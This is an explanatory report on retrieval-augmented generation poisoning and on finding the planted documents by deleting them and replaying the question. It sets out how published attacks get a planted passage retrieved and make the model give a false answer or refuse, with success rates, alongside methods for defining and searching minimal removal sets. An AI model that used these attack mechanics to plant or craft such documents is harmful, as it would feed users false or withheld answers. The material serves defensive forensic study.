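# Tracing poisoned documents in retrieval-augmented generation by testing which removals change the answer

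## How a poisoned document changes an answer, and what an investigator has to work with

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers a question by first looking up documents and then having a language model write an answer from them. Operators like it because they can update the documents without retraining the model, and because a model given relevant text is less likely to make things up. But an attacker who can edit a Wikipedia page, publish a page that a crawler will pick up, or write to a company wiki may be able to change the system's answers without altering the model. When a user reports a false or harmful answer, the operator has to work out which documents caused it. One approach is to remove documents and see whether the answer changes.

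### From question to answer

A RAG system has three parts. The corpus, D, is the collection of documents the system can search, often millions of short passages. The retriever selects documents for a question. The generator, written LLM, is the language model that composes the answer.

Some of the work happens before anyone asks anything. An encoder, itself a neural network, converts each document into an embedding, a long vector of numbers arranged so that texts with related meanings get similar vectors, and the system stores the results. When a question q arrives, an encoder converts it into a vector as well. The retriever scores every document by the similarity of its vector to the question's, usually with a dot product or a cosine, and returns the K documents with the highest scores. Researchers commonly set K to 5. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks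 to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, write this set as R(q, K, D). The system puts the K documents into a prompt together with the question, and the generator produces

answer = LLM(R(q, K, D), q).

The documents in the prompt are the context. A document outside the context has no effect on the answer, but it may enter the context if a higher-ranked document is removed.

Deployed systems usually have more stages than this. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical arrangement in which the system first cuts long source texts into chunks, so each "document" in the notation above is one chunk. After retrieval, a reranker reads the question together with each candidate chunk, rescores the candidates and keeps only the best few.

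### What a poisoned document has to do

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account of poisoning. The attacker picks a target question and a false target answer, for example "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" and "Tim Cook", and can add a few documents to the corpus but cannot read the rest of it or query the generator. A poisoned document must meet two conditions. The retriever must rank it among the top K for the target question (the retrieval condition), and the generator must give the target answer after reading it (the generation condition). Zou and colleagues require the generation condition to hold when the poisoned document is the only one in the context, reasoning that a document that works alone will probably also work alongside others. They write each document in two parts, one to match the question and one to carry the false claim.

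A poisoned document must be retrieved and must lead the model to the target answer, and comparison attacks show what happens when one of these conditions fails. The attacks planted five documents for each of 100 questions from Natural Questions, a benchmark whose corpus holds 2,681,468 passages. Documents that merely resembled the question took every place in the context but produced the target answer only 3% of the time. Text optimised to force a particular output, without regard to retrieval, never reached the context, and the success rate was 2%. When documents made false claims but lacked the text written to match the question, just under half of them reached the context, and the attack succeeded for 69% of questions. With both parts, the success rate was 97%. These tests used PaLM 2 as the generator, and GPT-4 gave the same 97% rate. Both models are long superseded, so the figures are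 dated, but research in the field is still organised around the two conditions.

An experiment in *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) isolates the generation condition by altering passages after retrieval. Among questions that the system answered correctly from clean context, the share of fooled answers was 35.7% with one altered passage, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three. The last figure is imprecise (105 trials, with a confidence interval from about 52% to 92%). In 418 control trials, the software requested an alteration but found nothing to edit, so the generator read clean text under otherwise identical conditions. The rate in those trials was 0.4%, which shows that the altered text caused the fooled answers.

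### One document or several, a false answer or none

PoisonedRAG usually plants five documents when the retriever returns five (K = 5), so the poison can fill the whole context. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, object that such attacks work only when poisoned documents outnumber the retrieved documents that support the correct answer, and that this is hard for an attacker to achieve. Their own attack, CorruptRAG, uses a single document that presents the correct answer as out of date. Later attacks also use a single document. Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, name the correct answer in the poisoned document and argue against it. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, invent a story in which events have made the correct answer obsolete and several authorities now endorse the attacker's answer.

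Removal tests depend heavily on the number of poisoned documents. If only one is responsible, deleting it ends the attack. If the context contains five and each can produce the false answer alone, deleting any one may not change the answer. Documents that produce the false answer only in combination cause a different problem.

Attacks also differ in the output they are meant to produce. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) sorts 13 published attacks on this basis. Targeted attacks are meant to produce a particular false answer to a particular question. Denial-of-service attacks are meant to make the generator refuse to answer, for example by replying "I don't know". Trigger-based denial-of-service attacks are meant to cause a refusal for every question that contains a chosen word or phrase.

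A refusal gives an investigator less to work with. It contains no false claim to search for in the corpus, and a cautious generator also refuses when nobody has attacked it. *In RAG We Trust?* reports that the system abstained in 31.3% of trials with clean context and 62.9% of trials with three altered passages.

Refusal attacks are also easier to dilute with passages that state the correct answer. The benchmark includes versions of each dataset with such passages added. On Natural Questions, the first level of enrichment cut one refusal attack's success rate from 85% to 3%. The stronger variant of CorruptRAG fell from 88% to 50% at that level and to 20% at the next, so well-covered facts are harder to poison than obscure ones.

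### How often the attacks succeed in 2026

In the widest recent comparison, Zhurekbay and colleagues tested five attacks on eight generators, with one planted document per attack. They used 100 questions per dataset, all of which the system had answered correctly before the attack, and set K to 5. As well as attacks already described, they tested AuthChain, which backs the false answer with invented experts or institutions, and a plain injection that pushes the answer directly. Success rates on Natural Questions for five of the generators were as follows, in per cent.

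| Generator | PoisonedRAG, one document | CorruptRAG | DenialRAG | AuthChain | Direct injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56 | 66 | 88 | 83 | 84 |
| GPT-5-mini | 50 | 83 | 79 | 65 | 84 |
| GPT-5.2 | 55 | 82 | 69 | 60 | 92 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46 | 76 | 44 | 38 | 54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 49 | 60 | 60 | 48 | 34 |

Newer models are not always better at resisting these attacks. Direct injection succeeded 92% of the time on GPT-5.2, compared with 41% on the older GPT-4o. CorruptRAG succeeded 91% of the time on GPT-5.5 when tested on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining facts.

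These rates probably run high, because Zhurekbay and colleagues counted any answer that contained the false string, even one that mentioned the claim in order to reject it. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) measured how much this can matter by scoring the same saved answers in two ways. The answers came from Llama-3-8B on HotpotQA, with one poisoned document. String matching gave 60 successes in 100. A language model that judged whether the answer endorsed the false claim counted 35, with nine more uncertain.

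Other 2026 results have to be read with their test conditions in mind. Lu and colleagues report success rates of 61% to 91% on four small open models, but their main Natural Questions index held only 115 to 127 clean passages instead of the original 2.7 million, so the poisoned document had little competition for retrieval. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) placed a coordinated pair of documents directly in the context to elicit harmful instructions. Across 15 scenarios per model, the attack succeeded in 46.7% of cases on GPT-5.3 and 93.3% on Llama 4.

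When Thornton tested the pair in a corpus of 67,941 security questions and answers, both documents ranked in the top five search results in 38% of 50 attacks. Adding keyword search to the vector search reduced this rate to zero. Attackers who optimised for both kinds of search raised it to between 20% and 44%, in a smaller sample of the corpus.

Chunking and reranking also hinder poisoned documents. Nie and colleagues measured how much of a poisoned text's similarity to the question remains in its best chunk. At their smallest chunk size, the median for PoisonedRAG was 0.32, and every text they tried fell below the 0.70 at which rerankers reliably promoted a chunk. An attack they then designed for such pipelines had a median of 0.81. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* similarly finds that reranking strongly weakens earlier attacks, but that a new one built to pass the reranker can still succeed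 with one document. A rate measured on a bare retriever is therefore a poor guide to a particular deployment, and could be too high or too low.

### The report and the investigator's access

Traceback, the search for the documents responsible for a wrong answer, starts from a user's complaint. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, define a misgeneration event as a question together with the wrong answer a user reported for it. Many chat products already have a feedback button that could supply both. The definition relies on the user's judgment that the answer was wrong, and the researchers assume that reports are honest. A misgeneration event also doesn't establish that anyone planted a document, since a generator can make the same mistake because of gaps or errors in what it learned in training.

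The investigator is normally the system's operator or someone working for them. They can read the whole corpus and query the retriever and generator as often as the budget allows. They usually can't inspect the internals of either model, because many operators rent both from a vendor. *Who Taught the Lie?* gives the example of the University of Mississippi's campus assistant, which combined an OpenAI embedding model with GPT-3.5-turbo. RAGForensics, from the *Traceback* paper, and RAGOrigin, from *Who Taught the Lie?*, both work within these limits.

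A log of the original prompt would help a good deal, since it records which K documents the generator received. Without one, the investigator has to rerun the retriever and hope that the corpus has not changed since.

### Why trace at all, if filters exist

Operators can try to stop poisoned documents from affecting answers, but a defence that works well in one setting can work poorly in another. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested AstuteRAG, which has the generator weigh the documents against its own knowledge. With GPT-5.2, it held the success rate of all five attacks to 12% or less across three datasets. With GPT-5-mini, the attacks succeeded between 31% and 77% of the time. Dahal and Xiong found that a detector based on retrieval scores caught 59 of 60 successful attacks when the context contained one poisoned document, but none when it contained five.

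Filters can introduce errors. TrustRAG discards suspicious passages and tries to resolve conflicts. In one of Dahal and Xiong's tests, it appeared to prevent 20 false answers and cause 20 new ones. When they read all 40 cases, they found that 16 of the preventions and 6 of the new errors were genuine.

Some poisoned documents will therefore get through, and a filter that blocks one bad answer may leave the document in the corpus for the next similar question. Traceback lets the operator delete the document and investigate which account, crawler or supplier it came from. But a false finding can lead to an accusation against whoever contributed the text, whereas a filter that drops a good document makes the answer to one question a little less accurate.

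### The precedent in training data

The idea comes from work on classifiers. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) considered an attacker who adds manipulated examples to a neural network's training data so that the trained model mislabels certain inputs. Given one such input and its wrong label, they wanted to find the training examples responsible. It is hard to single out individual examples because this kind of attack relies on the combined effect of many (10% of the training set in their main tests of mislabelled data). They therefore removed groups of examples that they could show were not responsible, until only the poisoned ones were left.

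Each round has two steps. For every remaining example they compute a gradient that approximates how the model's parameters would shift if it unlearned that example, and they split the examples into two clusters by the similarity of these gradients. They then test a cluster D₁ by fine-tuning the model F to forget it while preserving its behaviour on everything else, which yields a model F⁻. If x is the attack input and y the wrong label, the cluster counts as innocent when

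ℓ(F(x), y) ≥ ℓ(F⁻(x), y),

where ℓ is the loss, a number that falls as the model grows more confident in y. In words, forgetting the cluster has not weakened the attack. They discard innocent clusters and repeat until the remainder will not split or shrink further. Over six attacks on image and malware classifiers, precision was at least 98.4% (nearly everything they flagged was poison) and recall at least 96.8% (they missed very little of it).

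These methods mostly do not transfer to RAG. Computing gradients and fine-tuning both require the model's parameters, which the investigator usually does not have. Access to them would not solve the problem, because a poisoned document leaves the parameters of the retriever and generator unchanged and acts only by entering the context. Selection into the top K is also all or nothing, so there is no gradual change for a gradient method to follow.

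The poisoned documents are also a far smaller share of the data, five in 2.7 million rather than a tenth of a training set. Almost any large cluster of the corpus would pass the innocence test simply because none of its documents reach the context for this question.

The test itself does transfer to RAG, where it is much easier to remove something, replay the event, and see whether the error persists. Shan and colleagues had to approximate a model that had never seen the suspect data, and a full traceback took them between about two minutes and three and a half hours. An investigator with the logged prompt can delete a document from it and run the generator again, which takes one more query.

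## What it means for a removal to change the answer

Deleting one document and replaying the question shows whether that document made a difference on that run. An investigator usually also wants to find the smallest set of documents whose removal would have stopped the system from giving the reported answer. The result depends on what "removing" a document involves and on what counts as a changed answer, and published methods differ on both.

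### The formal problem

Let r be the answer reported for question q, and let D \ S be the corpus without the documents in S. Then S is a removal set if

LLM(R(q, K, D \ S), q) does not match r.

A flip is a change after which the answer no longer matches r. The problem is to find a removal set with as few documents as possible.

In the RAGForensics paper, Zhang and colleagues state a related objective for a batch of reports. Given questions q₁, …, qₙ and their wrong answers t₁, …, tₙ, they look for the set Dₚ that minimises

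(1/n) Σᵢ 𝕀[LLM(R(qᵢ, K, D \ Dₚ), qᵢ) matches tᵢ],

where 𝕀 equals 1 if the answers match and 0 if they don't. This is the share of wrong answers that persist after the deletion. They intend Dₚ to be the poisoned documents, but the formula has no term for the size of Dₚ. Deleting the whole corpus would usually bring the share to zero, because the generator would have nothing to read and their system prompt tells it to reply "I don't know" when it can't find the answer. The RAGForensics algorithm avoids this by deleting only documents that a language model has flagged, but that restraint comes from the procedure and not from the objective.

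The smallest-set problem instead requires the wrong answer to disappear and minimises |S|. A smaller set is better because deleting a sound document may spoil the answer to another question. A small set also lets a person read every suspect document, which would be impossible with millions.

There may be no set of documents whose removal changes the answer. If the generator picked up the false claim in training, it may repeat it whatever the corpus contains. Generators do fall back on their training. Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues (2025) found in *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* that GPT-5-mini sometimes guessed the right answer to HotpotQA questions without the documents it supposedly needed. Zhang and colleagues check for this by deleting every document that RAGForensics flags and resubmitting the question. If the same wrong answer comes back, they conclude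 that no attack caused it.

### Deleting from the prompt or from the corpus

In context removal, the investigator deletes a set of documents T from the context C in the logged prompt, without replacing them, and runs the generator on C \ T without rerunning the retriever. This is the right test of whether the generator relied on those documents when it produced the reported answer.

Deleting a document also moves the later ones up the prompt, and that shift alone can change the answer. *RAGE Against the Machine* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, gives an example in which a model had to name the best of three tennis players. Moving the first document to second place, without removing any, changed the model's answer from Roger Federer to Novak Djokovic.

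To mask suspect text, the investigator overwrites it and leaves the rest of the prompt where it was. This tests whether the answer depends on the masked words. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) uses a system that logs the full prompt and the position of each retrieved text in it to mask a whole document or a single phrase and replay the event.

However, the generator also reads whatever replaces the masked text. Li, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains*, studied systems in which one language model rewrites the retrieved passages before a smaller one answers. They replaced the correct answer in the rewritten text with a placeholder, then compared the smaller model's F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, with its score on the original passages. On one dataset, the score was 4.12 points higher than on the original passages with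 the usual placeholder, "[MASK]", but 3.33 to 7.81 points lower with four others. An investigator using only "[MASK]" would have drawn the opposite conclusion from one using any of the others. On the other dataset, the score was lower with all five placeholders.

As a placebo, they mask a random stretch of the same length and measure how far the score drops. Masking the correct answer lowered the score by 28 to 64 points more than the placebo did, far too much for the placeholder alone to explain. The same control would suit traceback. If masking an unrelated document of similar length also flips the answer, a flip from masking the suspect document is weak evidence against it.

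Corpus removal deletes the documents from D and retrieves again. The retriever still returns K documents, so the next ones in the ranking move up. *C²U in RAG* (2026), a paper on hiding chosen documents from search, reports the same effect in a system that adjusts the question's vector and leaves the index unchanged. When the target document dropped out of the top five, the next candidates took its place. Corpus removal is the test for an operator who wants to know whether deleting these documents would stop the system from giving this answer.

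The documents that move up after a removal may be poisoned too. The RAGOrigin paper (Zhang et al.) points out that an attacker who plants several documents may not get all of them into the top K. Some can rank just below the cut-off, where an investigator who studies only the logged prompt won't see them. These can keep the attack going after the operator deletes the documents above them.

Removing a document from the corpus changes two things at once, since that document leaves the context and another enters. Cui and Liu warn that editing stored text can suppress a wrong answer by changing what the retriever returns, without removing the text that caused it. Testing removal from the prompt as well helps separate the two effects. If deleting a document from the corpus changes the answer but deleting it from the prompt does not, the replacement document probably caused the change.

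In some systems, it isn't obvious what deleting a document requires. Graph-based retrieval extracts facts and names from documents and links them in a network, so a claim can remain in a derived record after its source is deleted. *Lightfoot* (2026) describes a design in which every such record depends only on what the system extracted from the surviving passages, and tests it on a corpus of 11,402 passages. The same audit found a case in which deleting a document from HippoRAG 2, an existing graph-based system, left it in a different state from one rebuilt without the document. In a removal test, D \ S refers to the rebuilt state.

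*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, groups traceback methods by whether they point to parts of the context, to documents or to whole datasets. Two tools in the same group can still disagree without either being wrong, if one tests removal from the prompt and the other tests removal from the corpus.

### A worked example

Consider a constructed case based on a question that Cui and Liu use as an illustration: "What is the capital of Australia?" The corpus holds six documents, which the retriever ranks in the order

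p1, p2, b1, p3, b2, b3.

Each p is a poisoned document that supports the answer "Sydney", and each b is a benign document that supports "Canberra". The retriever returns three documents (K = 3), and the generator gives whichever answer more of them support, with ties going to Canberra. The context is p1, p2 and b1, so the system answers "Sydney" by two to one, and a user reports the answer.

| Documents removed | Context after context removal | Answer | Context after corpus removal | Answer |
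|---|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | p2, b1 | Canberra | p2, b1, p3 | Sydney |
| p2 | p1, b1 | Canberra | p1, b1, p3 | Sydney |
| b1 | p1, p2 | Sydney | p1, p2, p3 | Sydney |
| p1 and p2 | b1 | Canberra | b1, p3, b2 | Canberra |
| p1 and p3 | p3 not in prompt | – | p2, b1, b2 | Canberra |
| p2 and p3 | p3 not in prompt | – | p1, b1, b2 | Canberra |

Context removal needs one document. Deleting p1 or p2 from the prompt leaves one vote each, and the tie goes to Canberra.

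Changing the answer by removing documents from the corpus takes two deletions. If the operator deletes only p1 or p2, p3 moves up and Sydney still wins by two to one. Deleting only p3, b2 or b3 leaves the original context unchanged. With two deletions, the answer changes only if the operator deletes two of the three poisoned documents, which leaves two benign documents and one poisoned one in the context.

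One poisoned document remains in both the corpus and the context whichever pair the operator deletes. The generator follows the other two documents in the context because they outnumber it. The poisoned document could still mislead the generator on a differently worded question that retrieves fewer of the benign documents.

The example also shows that the check for errors from training can fail if tracing misses some of the documents behind the wrong answer. An operator who finds only p1, deletes it and asks again will still get "Sydney". They might conclude that the generator had learned the error in training, when two other documents were causing it.

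Context removal can also require more deletions than corpus removal. Suppose the rules are the same but K is 2 and the ranking is p1, p2, b1. Deleting p1 from the prompt leaves only p2, so the answer is still Sydney and the investigator has to delete both documents. Deleting p1 from the corpus brings b1 into the prompt, and the tie between p2 and b1 gives Canberra after one deletion. The number of deletions needed in one kind of test therefore doesn't limit the number needed in the other.

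In corpus removal, suppose the retriever scores each document separately and at least K documents remain. If the lowest-ranked document in the new context was originally at position m, the context contains K of the first m documents, so the operator must have deleted the other m − K. The smallest removal set therefore corresponds to the smallest m for which some K of the first m documents produce a different answer. In the six-document example, every context formed from the first four documents after a deletion gives Sydney, but some contexts whose lowest-ranked document is the fifth give Canberra, so the minimum is 5 − 3 = 2 deletions.

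### Minimum and inclusion-minimal sets

A minimum removal set has the fewest documents of any removal set. There can be several minimum sets, all of the same size. The Sydney example has two under context removal and three under corpus removal. Rorseth and colleagues, in their paper on rules, note that a user can be overwhelmed by the number of explanations of this kind, and that the explanations can contradict one another.

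A removal set is inclusion-minimal if putting any one of its documents back restores the reported answer. This condition is weaker than being a minimum set, because a smaller set may also change the answer. Suppose a false answer appears exactly when document a is present with b or c. Removing a alone changes the answer. Removing both b and c also changes it, and restoring either one brings the false answer back. Both {a} and {b, c} are inclusion-minimal, but only {a} is a minimum.

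The distinction comes from software debugging. *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (Zeller and Hildebrandt, 2002) describes how to cut an input that crashes a program down to the part that causes the crash, in one case reducing 896 lines of HTML that crashed a web browser to a single tag. The method looks for the smallest part of the input that still causes the failure, whereas a removal test looks for the smallest set of documents whose absence stops it, but the same definitions apply. The paper's "global minimum" corresponds to the minimum removal set.

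They also distinguish two weaker conditions. A set is "1-minimal" if it stops working when it loses any single element, which is the condition used above for inclusion-minimal removal sets. It is a "local minimum" if no smaller set inside it works. Checking whether a removal set of ten documents is 1-minimal takes ten replays, one for each document put back. Checking whether it is a local minimum can take 2¹⁰ − 2 = 1,022, because putting back two documents might leave the answer flipped even when putting back either one alone does not.

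That can happen because documents interact, which is also why removing more documents is not always more effective. In the Sydney example, deleting p1 from the prompt changes the answer to Canberra. Deleting b1 as well leaves only p2, and the answer changes back to Sydney.

Rorseth and colleagues define a stricter test that excludes such cases. Their "omission rule" holds for a set of documents only if the chosen outcome occurs whenever those documents are absent, no matter which others are also absent. If the chosen outcome is "any answer except Sydney", the rule fails for p1 alone and for p2 alone, because either document gives Sydney when it is the only one left. It holds for p1 and p2 together, since neither b1 nor an empty context (a tie at zero) gives Sydney. Here the stricter test finds both poisoned documents in the prompt, while the smallest flip finds only one. But it takes more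 replays, and like any test on the logged prompt, it can't reveal p3.

### Which new answers count

The loosest criterion counts any answer that doesn't match the reported one as a flip, so an operator can apply it without a verified answer. Cui and Liu likewise define a change in the answer without reference to a correct one. They note that removing one poisoned text may not restore the right answer when several poisoned texts compete. Under the loosest criterion, a switch to another attacker's answer still counts as a flip.

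The strictest criterion counts a removal as changing the answer only if the new answer is correct. An operator would want to meet this criterion before telling the user that the problem is fixed, but someone has to supply the correct answer first.

Removals can meet the loose criterion every time but fail the strict one about half the time, as results from RAGForensics show. Zhang and colleagues collected 50 wrong answers for each of three attacks on each dataset, deleted the documents their method had flagged, and asked the questions again. On Natural Questions, the attacker's answer disappeared in every case, but only 52% to 56% of the new answers were correct. The others were refusals or different mistakes. On MS-MARCO, a dataset built from Bing searches, the attacker's answer again disappeared in every case, and 80% to 84% of the new answers were correct. On HotpotQA, 6% to 12% of the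 attacker's answers survived, and 40% to 54% of the answers were correct.

Abstentions are harder to classify. A generator that outputs "I don't know" has stopped spreading the false claim, which may be all the operator needs in an emergency. But deleting documents makes abstention more likely whatever they contained. Suppose the question asks for the capital of the country where a certain singer was born. A sound document gives her birthplace as Australia, and a poisoned one gives Australia's capital as Sydney. Deleting the sound document may well produce "I don't know", and if an abstention counts as a flip, the test will wrongly implicate that document.

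If the reported answer was a refusal, as in a denial-of-service attack, another refusal in different words counts as the same answer, and a substantive reply counts as a changed answer.

Rorseth and colleagues offer a general way to express all these criteria. The investigator defines a function O that returns 1 if an output has the property of interest and 0 otherwise, and a removal flips the answer if O goes from 1 to 0. In their medical example, O returns 1 if the system recommends any treatment for Long COVID that is not on a list of effective ones. Switching from one useless treatment to another therefore does not count as a flip, even though the words have changed completely. Such functions also suit harmful answers, where the danger comes from the kind of advice rather than a particular phrase.

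A yes-or-no result can hide an unclear case. Zeller and Hildebrandt let a test end as "unresolved" when a run neither passes nor reproduces the original failure. Traceback could likewise record abstentions separately, so that readers can see how many flips depend on them.

### Deciding whether two answers match

The simplest way to compare two answers is to check whether their text matches after removing superficial differences. RAGE, by Rorseth and colleagues, converts both answers to lower case, removes punctuation and trims spaces. This works for one-word answers. But "Sydney" and "The capital is Sydney" still differ, so an exact comparison would count a change in phrasing as a change in the answer.

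Checking whether the new answer contains the old one avoids that mistake but can miss a real flip. If the answer changes from "Sydney" to "Canberra, not Sydney", the test counts it as unchanged. Cui and Liu use containment for a different purpose, to pick out retrieved texts that might support the reported answer. Their own example shows the same weakness, because one of the sound texts mentions Sydney only to say that it is Australia's largest city but not its capital. Dahal and Xiong's comparison of string matching with a judge model showed that such errors can be common.

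A judge model compares the meanings of two answers. For RAGOrigin, Zhang and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini to decide whether a new response agrees with the reported one, because a generator may word its answer differently even when the context hasn't changed. In their HotpotQA tests, Rorseth and colleagues compare strings first and call a judge only if the strings differ. This order is sensible for detecting flips, since two identical short answers need no judge. But the judge makes mistakes, and it may give different verdicts on the same pair if its output is sampled at random.

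### When the same prompt gives different answers

Language models usually choose each word by sampling from a probability distribution, so a replay can produce a different answer even with nothing removed. The effect of a removal is therefore a change in the probability of the reported answer. Here π(S) is the probability that the system gives an answer matching r after the removal of S, and π(∅) is the probability with nothing removed.

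A single replay is a poor guide to whether removing a document changes the answer, because the answer can vary even when the prompt doesn't. Suppose the system gives the reported answer 60% of the time on the unchanged prompt. An investigator who deletes five irrelevant documents, one at a time, and replays once after each deletion has a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) of seeing a different answer at least once.

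The obvious control is to rerun the unchanged prompt several times first. Li and colleagues did a version of this at a temperature of 0.01, which makes the model choose the most likely word almost every time. When they reran unchanged contexts, the median difference from the original scores was zero per question. Low temperature therefore removes much of the noise, although some answers could still change even with a median of zero. Testing at low temperature also doesn't match what users experience if the deployed system runs at a higher one.

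The other remedy is to generate the answer repeatedly. *Evidence Contextualization and Counterfactual Attribution for Conversational QA over Heterogeneous Data* (Saha Roy, Foltyn and colleagues, 2024) removes a piece of evidence from the prompt, generates the answer m times, and averages the similarity of the new answers to the original. This measures how much the answer changed, but an investigator also needs a threshold to call the change a flip, such as requiring π(S) to be at most 5%.

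Low thresholds take many replays to verify. If the reported answer never appears in ten replays, its true probability could still be as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a probability above 5% takes 59 replays with no recurrence. A search that tries many sets will also tend to pick one that passed by chance, so the investigator should confirm the chosen set with fresh replays.

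The right threshold depends on the purpose. An operator checking whether a deletion has fixed the problem needs π(S) to be close to zero. Someone asking whether a document contributed to the error should look at the drop from π(∅) to π(S). A fall from 95% to 45% is strong evidence of influence, even though users would still see the false answer almost half the time.

The threshold can also change the size of the smallest set. In the six-document example, if the generator breaks ties by tossing a coin, deleting p1 from the prompt still gives Sydney half the time. That counts as a flip at a threshold of 50%, so deleting one document is enough, but at a threshold of 5% the investigator has to delete both p1 and p2.

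## Why the smallest removal set may not be the poisoned set

The minimum removal set can differ from the poisoned set, the documents an attacker planted. If the attacker planted only one document and it misleads the generator on its own, the two sets are the same. If the attacker planted several, the minimum removal set can leave out most of them and can include a document nobody tampered with.

### Necessary, sufficient and planted

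A document d in the context C is necessary for the reported answer r if deleting it changes the answer, so that LLM(C \ {d}, q) does not match r. It is sufficient if it produces the answer on its own, so that LLM({d}, q) matches r. An investigator can check either property by replaying the question q. Replaying cannot show whether an attacker planted d, because that depends on how the text got into the corpus. A document containing an honest mistake can be both necessary and sufficient.

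Suppose the context contains two documents of interest, a and b, when the system gives a wrong answer. The table shows three ways the answer might depend on them.

| Case | The wrong answer appears when | Necessary | Sufficient | Minimum removal sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decisive document | a is present | a | a | {a} |
| Two interchangeable documents | a or b is present | neither | a and b | {a, b} |
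| Two that work only together | a and b are both present | a and b | neither | {a} and {b} |

Deleting documents one at a time finds only those that are necessary for the answer. If documents a and b are interchangeable, this test finds neither, because the one that remains still produces the answer. An investigator who stopped there might conclude that neither document mattered, even though deleting both would change the answer.

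If documents a and b work only together, deleting either one changes the answer, so testing them one at a time implicates both. A minimum removal set contains only one of them, and the definition does not specify which.

That is a particular problem if b is a sound document and the attacker planted only a. Deleting either document changes the answer, so a search for the smallest set could remove the sound document and leave the poisoned one in place. Dahal and Xiong used 311 HotpotQA questions to test an attack of this kind, in which the false answer depends on combining legitimate and injected evidence.

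### How redundancy hides documents from single removals

*CUE-R* (Jain and Vedam, 2026), a framework for measuring what each retrieved passage contributes, includes a test on 51 HotpotQA questions for which the retriever had returned at least two passages supporting the correct answer. With Qwen-3 8B as the generator, deleting one of the two passages lowered the F1 score by an average of 0.205, deleting the other lowered it by 0.186, and deleting both lowered it by 0.493. Deleting poisoned documents together can likewise have a larger effect on a wrong answer than deleting them separately.

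For most questions, the answer probably depended mainly on one passage, sometimes the first and sometimes the second. On average, deleting both passages caused a drop only 0.046 larger than deleting whichever one mattered more for that question. The joint drop exceeds the sum of the two single drops, but that doesn't mean most pairs were interchangeable.

The two passages were interchangeable in seven questions (13.7%), where deleting either one alone did no harm but deleting both did. With so few questions, the true share could be anywhere from about 7% to 26%. Jain and Vedam call these pairs "complementary", but this report calls them interchangeable because either passage alone was enough to preserve the answer.

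In a test on 200 questions, adding a second copy of a passage left the share of correct answers at 58.5%, whereas deleting the passage cut it to 28.5%. Duplicates therefore seem to have little effect on the answer, but they can defeat a test that removes one document at a time. If a poisoned document and its copy both reach the context, deleting only one will probably not change the answer. Exact copies are easy to merge before testing, but paraphrases are harder to spot.

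Redundancy can be much more common in long visual documents, where the same figure may appear in both a chart and the text. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examines 157 facts in such documents. For 41% to 56% of them, masking one region left the answer unchanged, but removing every copy of the fact changed it. The rate for retrieved passages may be quite different because a retriever selects passages from a whole corpus.

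The same paper shows how benchmarks can hide the problem. In one benchmark it examines, the builders masked page elements one at a time to find the evidence for each answer, then discarded ambiguous cases. This filter kept 68% of the questions whose evidence appeared once on the page, but only 37% of those whose evidence appeared more than once. A tracing method that relies on single removals will look better on such a benchmark than it should.

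The generator can also produce a document's claim from its own memory, so removing the document may not change the answer. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tests whether removals can show if a claim came from the context or from training. It first deleted one passage and measured how much less likely the claim became. Across six models, this method had an AUROC between 0.541 and 0.667, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Deleting the whole context raised the range to between 0.619 and 0.751. The paper's explanation is that a model can often produce the same claim from its remaining sources or from memory, so the drop is small whichever source it used. Unlike a redundant document, the model's memory can't be deleted by an investigator, so some wrong answers have no removal set even though a poisoned document contributed to them.

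### How many poisoned documents a minimum set leaves behind

A simple model shows how much a minimum set can miss. Suppose that:

- the corpus contains M poisoned documents;
- the wrong answer appears exactly when at least t of them are in the context;
- whenever at least t of them survive in the corpus, the retriever returns at least t.

If the operator deletes s poisoned documents, M − s survive. The wrong answer persists if M − s ≥ t, because the retriever will still put t of them in the context. It disappears if M − s ≤ t − 1, because there are no longer enough to reach the threshold. Deleting sound documents doesn't help, since it leaves the number of poisoned survivors unchanged. The operator therefore needs

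s = M − t + 1

deletions, and t − 1 poisoned documents stay in the corpus. Any choice of M − t + 1 poisoned documents will do, so there are usually several minimum sets. For five poisoned documents, the numbers are:

| Threshold t | Documents in a minimum set | Poisoned documents left behind | Number of minimum sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
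| 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

With M = 5 and t = 3, a perfect search finds three of the five poisoned documents. It flags no clean documents, but it misses 40% of the poisoned ones. The Sydney example also fits the formula, with M = 3 and t = 2. With M = 1 and t = 1, the minimum set and the poisoned set are identical.

The poisoned documents left in the corpus are harmless for this question only while there are too few of them to produce the wrong answer. An attacker who can still write to the corpus can restore that answer by adding one more.

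The third assumption is optimistic. If M = 5, t = 3 and K = 5, but two of the poisoned documents rank far too low to be retrieved, the context holds three poisoned documents and two sound ones. Deleting one of the three brings in another sound document and flips the answer, so the minimum set contains one poisoned document and misses the other four. Under the first two assumptions, deleting M − t + 1 poisoned documents always flips the answer, so poor retrieval can only make the minimum set smaller.

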